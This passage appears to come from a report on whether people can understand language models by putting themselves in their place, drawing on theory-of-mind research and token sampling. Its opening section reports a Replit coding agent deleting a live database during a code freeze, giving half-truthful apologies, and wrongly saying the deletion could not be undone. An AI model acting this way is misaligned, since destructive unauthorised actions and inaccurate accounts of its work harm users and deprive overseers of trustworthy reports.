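# Applying theory of mind to language models: whether putting oneself in another's place works when the text has different causes

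## Theory of mind, folk psychology and the question about language models

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and use these to predict their behavior. People do this with one another constantly, seemingly in part by imagining themselves in the other person's place. They now also do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write fluently and in the first person. But a model produces sentences in a different way than a person does, and it is unclear whether imagining oneself in its place leads to true beliefs about it. This matters because users decide how far to trust a model partly by what they think it knows, wants or regrets.

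In July 2025, the venture capitalist Jason Lemkin was on the ninth day of a programming project with a coding agent from Replit. (An agent is a language model whose output can run as commands on a computer.) Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent had apparently deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nothing is supposed to change, and had then apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". PC Gamer's account of the same exchange quoted the agent's explanation as "I panicked instead of thinking".

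If a colleague had written that, most readers would conclude that she regretted what she had done and would take more care next time. It is easy to conclude the same about a chatbot that apologises. In the colleague's case, a reader has good grounds for the inference. He has written such messages himself when he felt bad, and he remembers that feeling bad made him check everything twice the following week. He infers a feeling from her words and her future conduct from that feeling, and both steps rely on her being like him. With the agent, he has the words, but it is not yet clear what else could support the inference.

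Lemkin does not seem to have been reassured. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had already written him an apology email at his request before the deletion, and he thought that it contained lies or half-truths. That the agent then did something worse proves little, because people also reoffend after apologizing. The Stack noted that Lemkin apparently did believe the agent's statement that it could not reverse the deletion, although Replit's documentation describes a rollback that covers database changes. A human colleague who said that data could not be recovered would usually have checked first.

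How strongly something seems to have a mind is also a poor guide to whether it has one. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of moving geometric shapes. Almost all the viewers described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*. Since moving shapes can prompt this response, an apology in good English certainly can too.

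### The capacity and its names

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) treats "mindreading", "theory of mind", "folk psychology" and "mentalizing" as labels for essentially the same capacity. In its example, Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who attributes this desire and this belief to Steve can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there. This report uses "theory of mind" or "mindreading" for the capacity, and "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions.

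According to the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, substantially revised November 2025), a mindreader must attribute attitudes such as belief and desire, attribute contents to them, and appreciate how the attitudes fit together. To read Steve's mind, for example, one has to see that he wants a banana, not just that he wants something, and that this desire together with his belief about the store will send him there.

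The name "theory of mind" is unfortunate because it suggests that people read minds by applying a theory, and the main dispute in the field is whether they do. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because people can use a system of inferences about them to make predictions.

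Premack and Woodruff's subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a human actor trying and failing to reach some bananas, then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on one problem, in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to reach them. They also considered another explanation, which they called empathy, that Sarah put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. If so, her choices should not depend on who the actor was. The man in the first tapes was Keith, Sarah's favourite trainer. Premack and Woodruff filmed the same problems again with another man, "Bill", whom she did not much like. For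 each man, they offered her a photograph of a good outcome and one of a bad outcome, usually a mishap. Sarah picked the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill.

Premack and Woodruff concluded that these data did not support the empathy view. That seems right, but the result also supports their own view less than one might hope. As they acknowledge, Sarah may have been choosing what she wanted to happen to Bill rather than predicting what he would do. Still, the choice between inferring what is in another mind and putting oneself in its place was there from the beginning.

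### Sally and Anne

Developmental psychologists soon had a better test for mindreading, which used false beliefs. Mindreading is hard to test because most people's beliefs are true most of the time. If a toy is in the box and everyone knows it, a child can predict where others will look for it just by thinking about where the toy is, without considering anyone's beliefs. Predicting from the toy's location and predicting from a person's beliefs give different answers only when that person believes something untrue.

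In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner used this idea to build a test now known as the false-belief task. In the best-known version, a child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the toy. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the original place, since Sally does not know the toy was moved. Children of four and five mostly give this answer, while three-year-olds typically point to where the toy really is. In Wimmer and Perner's original version, which used a puppet called Maxi and a piece of chocolate, none of the children between three and four answered correctly.

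In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne task to three groups of children. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pass rates were 85 per cent for typically developing four-year-olds, 86 per cent for children with Down syndrome and 20 per cent for autistic children. For a long time many researchers took this as evidence that autistic people lack a theory of mind. That conclusion is now in serious doubt. According to reviews cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classic findings often fail to replicate, many autistic people pass the tests, and different measures of theory of mind agree poorly.

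Researchers have a similar disagreement about infants. Some nonverbal experiments suggest that children of fifteen months, or even thirteen, expect people to act on false beliefs. Ted Ruffman and Perner replied that infants could get the same result by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which doesn't involve belief. A correct answer about Sally is therefore some evidence of mindreading, but more than one process can produce it.

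### Simulation and theory

According to simulation theory, we understand others mainly by re-creating their mental states in our own minds and attributing the result to them. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the view independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989. Its precursors include David Hume's and Adam Smith's accounts of sympathy. A chess player who wonders what her opponent will do next can imagine sitting on the other side of the board with the opponent's aims, work out what she would play, and expect that move. She needs no general information about how chess players think, because she can use her own ability to play chess. A child who passes the Sally-Anne task may similarly imagine having left the toy in the old place and find that she would look for it there. Simulation succeeds only if the two minds work in much the same way.

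Theory-theorists hold that we understand others by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. This knowledge is largely tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it. One of its principles is that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, she will, other things being equal, decide to perform that action. On this view, a child who passes the Sally-Anne task knows, in some sense, that people look for things where they believe them to be. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars put forward the basic idea in 1956, and Adam Morton named the view in 1980. Its defenders disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Some, including Alison Gopnik, think children build it up much as scientists do, by guessing and revising, while others think much of it is innate.

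Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols illustrated the contrast with an aeroplane. One can predict how a plane will behave in bad weather by calculating from its specifications and aerodynamic theory, or by building a model of the plane and observing it. In simulation theory, predicting another person is like using the second method, with the person making the prediction serving as the model.

Many researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory to understand others. Heal came to restrict simulation to the rational part of mental life. If I know that you want sushi and believe that a certain restaurant delivers it, I can work out what you will decide by reasoning as if I were you. But if I know you have swallowed an unfamiliar drug, that reasoning will not help, and I need information about what the drug does to people. Goldman thinks people also use theory to choose which beliefs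 and desires to put into the simulation. Some philosophers doubt that everyday understanding depends so much on either kind of mindreading. A customer in a restaurant can predict what the waiter will do quite well from knowing how restaurants work, without thinking about what the waiter believes.

The worry about language models therefore rests partly on a disputable premise, that people understand others by putting themselves in their place. The worry is that this must go wrong when the other is a machine that produces sentences by different means. That difference is a direct threat to understanding insofar as people rely on simulation. If they rely on theory instead, any problem would be that generalisations they learned from people may not hold for models. Users can partly check this and revise generalisations that fail.

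Daniel Dennett objected to the simulationists that if he imagined being a suspension bridge in the wind, what came to mind would depend on his knowledge of physics, so the "simulation" would really be theory. Heal and Goldman agreed that a theory has to guide the simulation when the target is radically different from oneself, but they held that other people are similar enough to simulate without one. So even on the leading simulationists' view, a user would need a theory to understand language models if they turned out to be more like bridges than like people.

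### Two questions about models

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. In pretraining, engineers run it over a very large body of text and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In post-training, they adjust the numbers further, using examples, preferences and rewards, so that it writes the way a helpful assistant would. A system of this sort produced both the apology to Lemkin and the command that wiped his database.

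"Theory of mind and language models" may refer to whether people can use their theory of mind to understand models, or to whether models have a theory of mind themselves and can work out what Sally believes. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. A three-year-old fails the Sally-Anne task, yet her parents can readily tell what she is thinking. A system might also answer every question about Sally correctly and still be nothing like the person trying to imagine being it.

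A user reading a model's apology needs to know whether people can usefully apply theory of mind to models, so that question comes first. But models' own ability to track mental states is also relevant. If a model keeps track of what its user believes, anyone who wants to predict its output has to take this into account, because it may write something different to a user who thinks the data are lost than to one who knows about the rollback. The source of any such ability matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes models' uneven performance on theory-of-mind tests to linguistic regularities that they pick up from the way people talk about minds. If that is right, folk psychology might fit a model's output rather well because the model learned from text full of people who act on their beliefs and say sorry, which has little to do with whether the model is like us.

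Premack and Woodruff faced a version of this problem with Sarah. Besides empathy, they had to consider whether she was only completing familiar sequences by choosing the photograph that usually comes next. They thought this could not explain success in novel situations. The suspicion is harder to dismiss with a language model, because it was first trained to predict what comes next. But a system might have to represent beliefs to predict text about believers, so the training objective does not settle the question.

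### Predicting, explaining and detecting experience

A person may mindread a model to predict what it will do, to explain why it did something, or to learn whether it feels anything. A method that works for one of these purposes may not work for the others. This is easy to overlook because folk psychology serves all three at once when applied to people.

When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission, a confession and an apology were about the most predictable replies. Someone could have predicted them by imagining being caught like that, or just by having noticed that chatbots tend to apologise when users scold them. But Lemkin also needed to know whether the agent would run such commands again, and predicting the apology correctly gives little reason for confidence in a prediction about commands. In people, apologising and taking more care go together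 to some extent because regret prompts both. One would have to find out whether anything in the agent connects its apologies with the commands it runs later.

Explaining behavior takes more than predicting it. "I panicked" offers a cause, since panic makes people act before they think. It explains the deletion only if something in the network played the same role before the command ran. The apology is poor evidence of that, because it came afterwards, in answer to an accusation, and is the sort of thing a person would write whether or not it was true. Theory-theorists have usually assumed that predicting and explaining are the same operation run in opposite directions, so anyone who can do one can do the other. Kristin Andrews has challenged this assumption even for humans, and there seems to be still less reason to accept it for models.

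Sally is a puppet. The four-year-old who says that Sally will look in the old place gets the story right by attributing a belief to something that has none, so the child's success doesn't show that the puppet has a mind.

Whether a model feels anything is a separate question. A colleague's apology is evidence of regret because regret often causes people to apologize, and because we have independent reason to think other people can feel it. To treat the agent's apology the same way, we would need some reason to think a feeling was among its causes. Being able to predict the apology does not give us that reason, and failing to predict it would not have shown that the agent felt nothing. A user who wonders whether the agent deserves sympathy needs to know whether it feels regret, but a user deciding whether to give it access to a live database again can learn much of what they need from how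 often it deletes data.

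## How people simulate another mind, and the similarity this requires

Simulation theorists disagree about how imagining another person's situation leads to a belief about that person. The best developed answer is Alvin Goldman's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in three stages. Suppose Ruth is playing chess against Clara and wants to predict her next move. First, Ruth pretends to have Clara's beliefs and goals. She imagines that she has the black pieces, wants to win, and has seen that her bishop is under attack. She feeds these pretend states into the process she uses for her own decisions, which produces a decision to retreat the bishop. The process runs "off-line", meaning that it doesn't lead her to act. Second, she recognises that the resulting state is a decision rather than, say, a hope. Third, she attributes that decision to Clara, and so believes that Clara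 will retreat the bishop.

Robert Gordon thinks the second stage is unnecessary. If Ruth wants to know whether Clara believes the bishop is in danger, she can ask, from inside the pretence, whether the bishop is in danger, without inspecting her own mind. Peter Carruthers objects that this works for beliefs at best, since it is hard to see which question about the chessboard would tell Ruth what Clara fears or intends. But both versions depend on the first stage. If the process Ruth runs there differs from Clara's, recognising and attributing the result carefully can't correct for the difference.

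There is decent evidence that some imagining uses the same mechanisms as the real experience. Patients whose brain damage makes them miss the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. In a brain-imaging study by Bruno Wicker and colleagues, the same region responded when people smelled something foul and when they watched disgusted faces. People with Huntington's disease have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces. But they still know what disgust is and can recognise it from other visual cues, so knowledge seems to make up for some of what they can no longer simulate. Direct evidence is scarce for beliefs and decisions, which matter more in chess. Simulationists argue that evolution would probably have reused the existing mechanism rather than produced a second one.

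### Resemblance and reuse

On Goldman's account, Ruth's imagined decision simulates Clara's real one if it resembles Clara's decision in some significant respect, such as its content or its role in her thinking, and if resembling is one of its functions. Goldman added the second condition because resemblance runs both ways. Without it, if Ruth pictured a banana that Clara was looking at, Clara's seeing the banana would wrongly count as a simulation of Ruth's picture. The condition rules this out because ordinary seeing lacks that function, which mental images plausibly have.

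Susan Hurley objected that this still counts too much as simulation. A brilliant reasoner who knew everything about vision could infer what Clara's experience is like and form an image that resembles it, but theory-theorists think we understand other minds through this kind of inference from a body of information. Hurley proposed defining simulation as reuse. Ruth must produce her image with the same type of mechanism that produces Clara's experience, but use it for a secondary purpose. Goldman replied that reuse isn't enough either. Ruth is not simulating Clara if she uses her visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Clara looks at a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia's final definition requires both resemblance and reuse.

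Whether Ruth can simulate a target that lacks the mechanism depends on which of these definitions is used. If simulation requires reuse, she cannot, because the target contains nothing of the type she is reusing. If resemblance is enough, she can, provided that the target has mental states and hers resemble them. If it has no mental states, she isn't simulating it on either definition, even if she vividly imagines being it.

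Her predictions could still be right. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding, in *Simulation Theory*, uses Justin Fisher's helpful distinction between concrete and abstract replication. A working model rocket concretely replicates a real rocket because the two are the same type of system, and the model is a good guide to the real one only if the fine details match. A person and a pocket calculator that both add 2 and 3 replicate each other only abstractly, because they reach the same answer in different ways. Spaulding argues that "simulation" should mean concrete replication, because abstract replication is very common (an abacus also replicates a person's addition) and because even someone who predicts others by theory may abstractly replicate their reasoning.

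That seems a sensible way to use the word. But one can also predict a system without sharing its mechanism. To find out what the calculator will display, I add 2 and 3 myself. However, I have no particular reason to expect our answers to keep agreeing. On some cheap calculators, dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 gives 0.9999999, which I would not have predicted from my own arithmetic. Having the same mechanism matters for prediction mainly because it gives us reason to expect agreement in cases we haven't checked.

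### Two sources of error

To predict by simulation, one needs inputs and processes close enough to the target's for the results to match. Call this the similarity condition. A little notation helps to separate the two ways of failing it, though it is purely expository and nobody supposes that people calculate with it. Let x be the target's real inputs, meaning what she believes, wants and perceives, and let x′ be the inputs that the simulator imagines. Let f be the simulator's own process and g the target's. The simulator predicts f(x′), and the target does g(x). When the outcome is a number, the error in the prediction is

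f(x′) − g(x) = (f(x′) − f(x)) + (f(x) − g(x)).

The first bracket on the right is the input error, which comes from imagining the wrong situation, beliefs or desires. The second is the process error, which would remain even if the simulator imagined all of these correctly.

Suppose Ruth wants to predict how many minutes Clara will spend on her next move. Ruth always spends a tenth of her remaining time on a move, and Clara always spends a fifth. Clara has 40 minutes left, but Ruth misreads the clock and thinks Clara has 60. Ruth imagines having 60 minutes herself and predicts that Clara will take 6, but Clara takes 8. If Ruth had read the clock correctly, she would have predicted 4. The input error is therefore 6 − 4 = 2 minutes and the process error is 4 − 8 = −4 minutes, which add up to a total error of −2 minutes.

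Because the two errors partly cancel, Ruth would do worse if she read the clock correctly. She would predict 4 minutes and be wrong by 4. If she had misread the clock more badly, as 80 minutes, she would have been exactly right. So learning more about someone's situation does not always improve a simulation, and a correct prediction does not show that two minds work alike. To find out whether they do, Ruth would have to predict Clara's moves over many positions and clock times.

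Explanation is more vulnerable to this problem. Spaulding describes a "retrodictive" kind of simulation, in which we start from what someone did and ask which mental states would have led us to do it. Suppose Ruth can't see the clock and watches Clara think for 8 minutes. Ruth would take that long herself if she had 80 minutes left, so she concludes that Clara believes she has plenty of time. But Clara knows she has 40. Nothing Ruth has observed conflicts with her explanation, so she may keep believing it until she sees the clock.

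The two minds must be similar in the particular process being simulated. If Ruth and Clara choose chess moves in the same way but decide when to resign in quite different ways, Ruth could predict Clara's moves but not when she will resign.

### The suspension bridge

Dennett objected that imagining oneself to be a suspension bridge is only a way of applying one's beliefs about physics. This is clearest when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone thinks that no bridge can carry more than its own weight. If he imagines being a two-ton bridge with a three-ton elephant walking across it, he will imagine collapsing, though a real two-ton bridge might hold the elephant. The result of his "simulation" comes only from his own false principle. Dennett, who thinks that we predict people by treating them as rational agents, saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different.

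Goldman's reply, that other people are similar enough to simulate without a theory, relies on what he called process-driven simulation. If Ruth makes decisions the way Clara does, she can get from Clara's beliefs and goals to Clara's move without knowing how either of them decides. In the notation above, f and g agree, so the process error is zero however little Ruth knows about f, though she may still need knowledge to get the inputs right. She can't simulate the bridge this way because she has no suitable process of her own to run.

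This is a good reply, but it works only when the target is like the simulator in relevant ways. We can easily imagine being something very unlike us, such as a bridge, so the ease of imagining isn't evidence of that similarity.

Frank Jackson argued that the reply fails even for people. To use her own mind as a guide to Clara's, Ruth must assume that they are alike. She presumably gets this assumption from a general principle such as "human beings are psychologically similar", which is a piece of theory. The usual answer is that Ruth and Clara have to be similar, but Ruth doesn't have to believe that they are. The philosopher Robins doubts that Goldman can keep simulation distinct from theory-theory, and argues that process-driven simulation is a variant of theory-theory, given what tacit knowledge requires.

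The answer about salt seems right, and it explains how Ruth can simulate Clara successfully without having thought about whether they are alike. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a simulation. If Ruth simulated a strange kind of target, her own decision process would still produce an answer, and it would probably feel just as convincing as her answers about Clara. She couldn't learn from simulation alone whether to rely on it. She would need some evidence that the target works as she does, or a record of predictions that came true.

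### Three ways of taking another's place

"Putting yourself in someone's place" can mean several things. Suppose Clara is a reckless chess player who loves to sacrifice pieces, and Ruth is a cautious one. If Ruth imagines herself in Clara's seat but keeps her own temperament, she will predict a quiet defensive move and probably be wrong.

Gordon thinks Ruth can do better by imagining being Clara. In his example, someone simulating a "Mr Tees" shifts perspective so far that "I", within the pretence, refers to Mr Tees, much as an actor becomes a character. Ruth would take on Clara's impatience and taste for risk, and within that pretence the sacrifice would look attractive. Ruth and Clara therefore need not be as alike to begin with, but Ruth must know how Clara differs from her and be able to alter her own decision-making to match.

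Gordon's *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* says we simulate other people by correcting our own perspective. We start by projecting it onto the other person and aim to end up projecting ourselves into theirs. We expect someone walking towards a puddle to go round it because we would want to keep our own feet dry. If a sprinter comes to a puddle during a race, we weigh our own wish to stay dry against our own wish to win, and the answer may depend on whether the race is only practice. If the sprinter then does something we didn't expect, we adjust the imagined perspective and try again. Gordon compares this to video compression, which saves space by predicting each frame from the one before and recording only the differences. The method saves very little when the film cuts to an unrelated scene, and correcting our own perspective would presumably help as little with a target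 that had hardly anything in common with us.

In Jane Heal's version, which she calls co-cognition, Ruth thinks about the same subject matter as Clara, the position on the board, and doesn't need to think about anyone's mind. If she sees that moving the knight wins the queen, she expects Clara to see it too. Similarly, I can do a sum to predict your answer to it, or reason from a theory I share with the experts in a field to predict what they will conclude. Stich and Nichols, in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, call Heal's a "quite distinctive" version of simulation theory, and there is some doubt whether it is simulation at all. In an example that Spaulding takes from William Ramsey, a baseball fan sees that a runner has strayed too far from first base, sees that the pitcher has noticed, and predicts a throw to first. Her perception and reasoning were much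 like the pitcher's, but she was using them in the ordinary way, to find out what was going on in the game.

Co-cognition requires little similarity between two people. Ruth can predict Clara's chess moves without sharing her temperament or having a similar brain, as long as both of them are good at chess. For the same reason, doing a sum yourself is a good way to predict a calculator's answer. But Ruth learns very little from co-cognition about Clara's moods, bad habits and blunders. Heal accepts this limit, since she confines simulation to rational transitions between thoughts. Co-cognition works best when the target is competent at the task, and Ruth has to know beforehand that Clara is.

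### Egocentric error

To simulate Clara, Ruth must keep her own knowledge and preferences out of the pretence. Simulation theorists call this quarantining. It takes effort, and people often fail at it even when the target is another person. If Ruth has spent ten minutes planning a trap, she may find it hard to believe that Clara hasn't noticed it. This is an egocentric error, a mistaken attribution caused by leaving something of one's own in the simulation.

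In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, the listeners identified 3 songs out of 120. The tappers had predicted that the listeners would identify half. A tapper hears the tune in her head while she taps, and apparently struggles to imagine hearing only the knocking. This looks like pure input error. The tappers' minds needn't work differently from the listeners', since a tapper who heard only the knocking would presumably have done just as badly.

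Psychologists call this tendency to credit others with one's own knowledge the curse of knowledge. It fits simulation theory well, since people who simulate others may fail to keep their own knowledge out of the simulation. But it doesn't show that people simulate, because it has another possible explanation. Tullis and Feder (2022) ran four experiments on how repeated exposure to trivia questions biases people's estimates of what others know. They assumed that people judge others' knowledge by weighing salient cues, including whether they can answer the question themselves. Someone who thinks "I found that easy, so most people will" is using herself as evidence about others without imagining being any of them.

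Shaun Gallagher has asked how simulation could be reliable when people's motives and beliefs vary so much. Simulationists reply that perception and reasoning work in much the same way in most people, and that where people do differ, we make egocentric errors, as simulation theory predicts. This commits them to the view that when people misread another mind, they should tend to attribute their own mental states to it.

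### The argument from error

In *Against simulation* (2005), the psychologist Rebecca Saxe argues that many mistakes do not fit this pattern. She begins with the example of a rubber ring that shoots out of the end of a spiral waterslide. Many people think the ring will keep curving through the air, and almost nobody thinks it will curve the other way, so they seem to have a mistaken theory of motion. Someone who slid a miniature ring down a scale model would also make errors, in Saxe's view, but these would fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. If our errors about other minds are systematic, they suggest that we are using a theory.

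This part of the argument is too quick, because simulation can also produce systematic errors. A scale model with a rougher surface than the real slide would make every ring land short, and a simulator whose process differs from the target's would be wrong in the same direction each time. The kind of error matters more than whether it is systematic, and Saxe describes some errors that are hard for simulation theory to explain.

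In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult saw a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. They both watched as a bead was moved from the round dish into a bag, with its colour hidden. Only the child knew it was green. Ruffman then asked the child what colour the adult thought it was. A child who simulated the adult's ignorance should have said that he didn't know, and a child who made an egocentric error should have said green. Most children said red, and none said yellow. According to Saxe, they were applying the crude rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

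Adults make this kind of error too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often each was responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Undergraduates who had never met the couples expected an even larger bias. If the husbands and wives had predicted each other's answers by imagining how they would answer themselves, they should have expected even-handed answers. They seem instead to have relied on the popular belief that people are self-serving.

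Simulationists have usually blamed these errors on wrong inputs rather than on the process of simulation. Saxe accepts this explanation for the curse of knowledge, but asks why the inputs in the other cases would be wrong in exactly these ways. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* responds case by case, arguing that simulation theory can explain children's errors as well as adults' generous and cynical ones.

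Some of the cases do look answerable. Saxe mentions Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary volunteers followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Most of us confidently expect people to refuse, but someone who only imagines the experiment leaves out the experimenter standing over her and the awkwardness of stopping halfway. She will leave them out every time, so she will make the same error consistently, about herself as well as others. The children with the beads are harder to explain. Perhaps a child who tries to set aside her knowledge that the bead is green rules out green altogether and is left with red. Without independent evidence that children do this, though, this explanation only redescribes the mistake. The marriage study seems harder still, because the simpler the simulation, the more accurate it would have been.

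Saxe suggests that simulation may play a part if a theory of mind supplies its inputs and shapes the simulator's picture of how people reason. This accounts for all the errors but loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive. It also means that people who imagine being someone else may rely on their own opinions about what such people are like.

### Autistic and non-autistic people

If understanding others depends on similarity, people whose minds differ should have trouble understanding each other. The sociologist Damian Milton proposed that the difficulty between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual, whereas the older view that autistic people lack a theory of mind places it on one side only. *The social self* quotes his description of this "double empathy problem" as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)", which is more likely when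 their dispositions are very different. As *Do you feel me?* notes, Milton based this on his own experience, anecdotes and limited qualitative data, so it needed testing.

Early experiments gave the similarity condition some support. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which autistic observers predicted the movements of autistic people better than those of non-autistic people, while non-autistic observers did the reverse. A result about faces gives less support. Non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people than in photographs of non-autistic people, but autistic observers were equally bad at recognising the autistic expressions. If the difficulty came from a mismatch between observer and target, the autistic observers should have done better.

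The best-known experiment used a version of the game Telephone. Catherine Crompton and colleagues arranged 72 adults into chains, told the first person in each chain a story, and had each person retell it to the next. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people. Chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster, and people in them reported less rapport.

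The 2025 follow-up was much larger, with 311 adults at three universities in Britain and the United States. A journal had accepted its hypotheses before the researchers collected the data. Each six-person chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. This time, Crompton and colleagues found no extra loss in the mixed chains. The data favoured a model without chain type over one that included it, by about 8 to 1 for the fictional story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage. The only difference in the rate of loss, which they had not predicted, was that autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains. The effect was small, only just reached statistical significance, and did not appear with the factual passage.

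Rapport did not follow similarity very closely either. On a 500-point scale, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher than tellers in mixed chains and about 33 points higher than tellers in autistic chains. So being in a chain with people of the same group went with better rapport for non-autistic participants but made little difference for autistic ones.

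Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may explain the change, because matches and mismatches in age, gender or ethnicity could have masked the effect of autism. The task may also have little to do with mindreading, since a person can listen to a story and repeat it without working out what the teller believes or wants. Both the original study's evidence for the similarity condition and the follow-up's evidence against it are therefore weak, and the double empathy problem has lost what looked like its most direct experimental support.

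The researchers also raise the possibility that autistic participants were "masking", or working hard to fit in with the non-autistic people they met. If so, they may have compensated for a real difference by using what they had learned, over years of living among non-autistic people, about how they talk and react. The study did not measure masking, so this is conjecture.

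## How a language model comes to produce a sentence

Whether a language model meets the similarity condition depends on how it produces its sentences. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a good example. Someone asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar. It gave the ordinary popular-science explanation that ripe fruit provided quick energy when calories were scarce and that poisonous plants rarely taste sweet. But it also referred to "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology", as if it were human.

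### From text to probabilities

Before text reaches the network, software cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into 359, 71 and 66291. The network converts each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that roughly encodes what the token might mean. It then repeatedly revises the vectors using the surrounding text. For instance, the vector for "bat" may at first have features related to both animals and sports, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

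At the end, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Given the phrase "So long and thanks for", an imagined model in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

Pretraining is what makes these probabilities any good. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and learns the right answer after each guess. The penalty for each guess, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the total as

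L = − Σ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁),

where xₖ is the k-th token of a text and the sum runs over every token in every training text. If the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gave only 0.05, the loss is 3.00. An algorithm then nudges the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, in the direction that makes the loss smaller.

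*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the probability the model assigns to the training text. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

For the sugar answer, suppose the training text contains many passages beginning "Humans crave sugar because", and that 60 per cent continue with "our" (as in "our ancestors"), 30 per cent with "their" and 10 per cent with "early" (as in "early humans"). These figures are invented, but "our" should be common because humans wrote almost all the text about human evolution. A model that gave the three tokens exactly these probabilities would have an average loss of about 0.90 at this point in the text. A model that almost ruled out "our", because computer programs have no ancestors, might give them probabilities of 0.01,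 0.69 and 0.30 instead. Its average loss would be about 3. Pretraining would therefore push it towards writing "our", and the loss formula doesn't measure whether the words are true of the model.

### Choosing a token

The network supplies only the probabilities. A short separate program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this hundreds of times produced the answer about sugar.

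A setting called temperature controls how much the random choice favours the likelier tokens. Before it computes probabilities, the network gives each token w a score s(w). According to the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, the probability of w at temperature T is

p(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens v in the vocabulary. At T = 1, these are the probabilities that the model learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and higher ones shift it towards rare tokens, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, explain. Setting T to 0.5 doubles every score, which has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In the sugar example, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, and dividing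 each by 0.46 gives the right-hand column.

| Next token | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "our" | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| "their" | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "early" | 0.10 | 0.02 |

All three tokens can lead to the same explanation of why people like sugar, but only "our" suggests that the writer is human. At a temperature of 1, the model would begin with one of the other two tokens four times out of ten, so random sampling may determine whether a reader sees any sign of a human author here.

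The phrases in the real answer also depend on one another. Once "our ancestors" is in the text, the network uses it to compute what comes next. Writers who say "our ancestors" seldom go on to say "their bodies", so "our bodies" becomes more probable. Counting three separate hints of a human author would therefore overstate the evidence.

Most services adjust the sampling further, because there are so many improbable tokens that one of them will sometimes be drawn. The Washington slides give the example of a model continuing "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling prevents most of this by discarding the least likely tokens before the draw. Users have sometimes been able to change these settings. AWS's *Request and Response* lists a temperature between 0 and 1 for Claude models, with 1 as the default. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many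 companies' models, notes that the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

### What the objective does not settle

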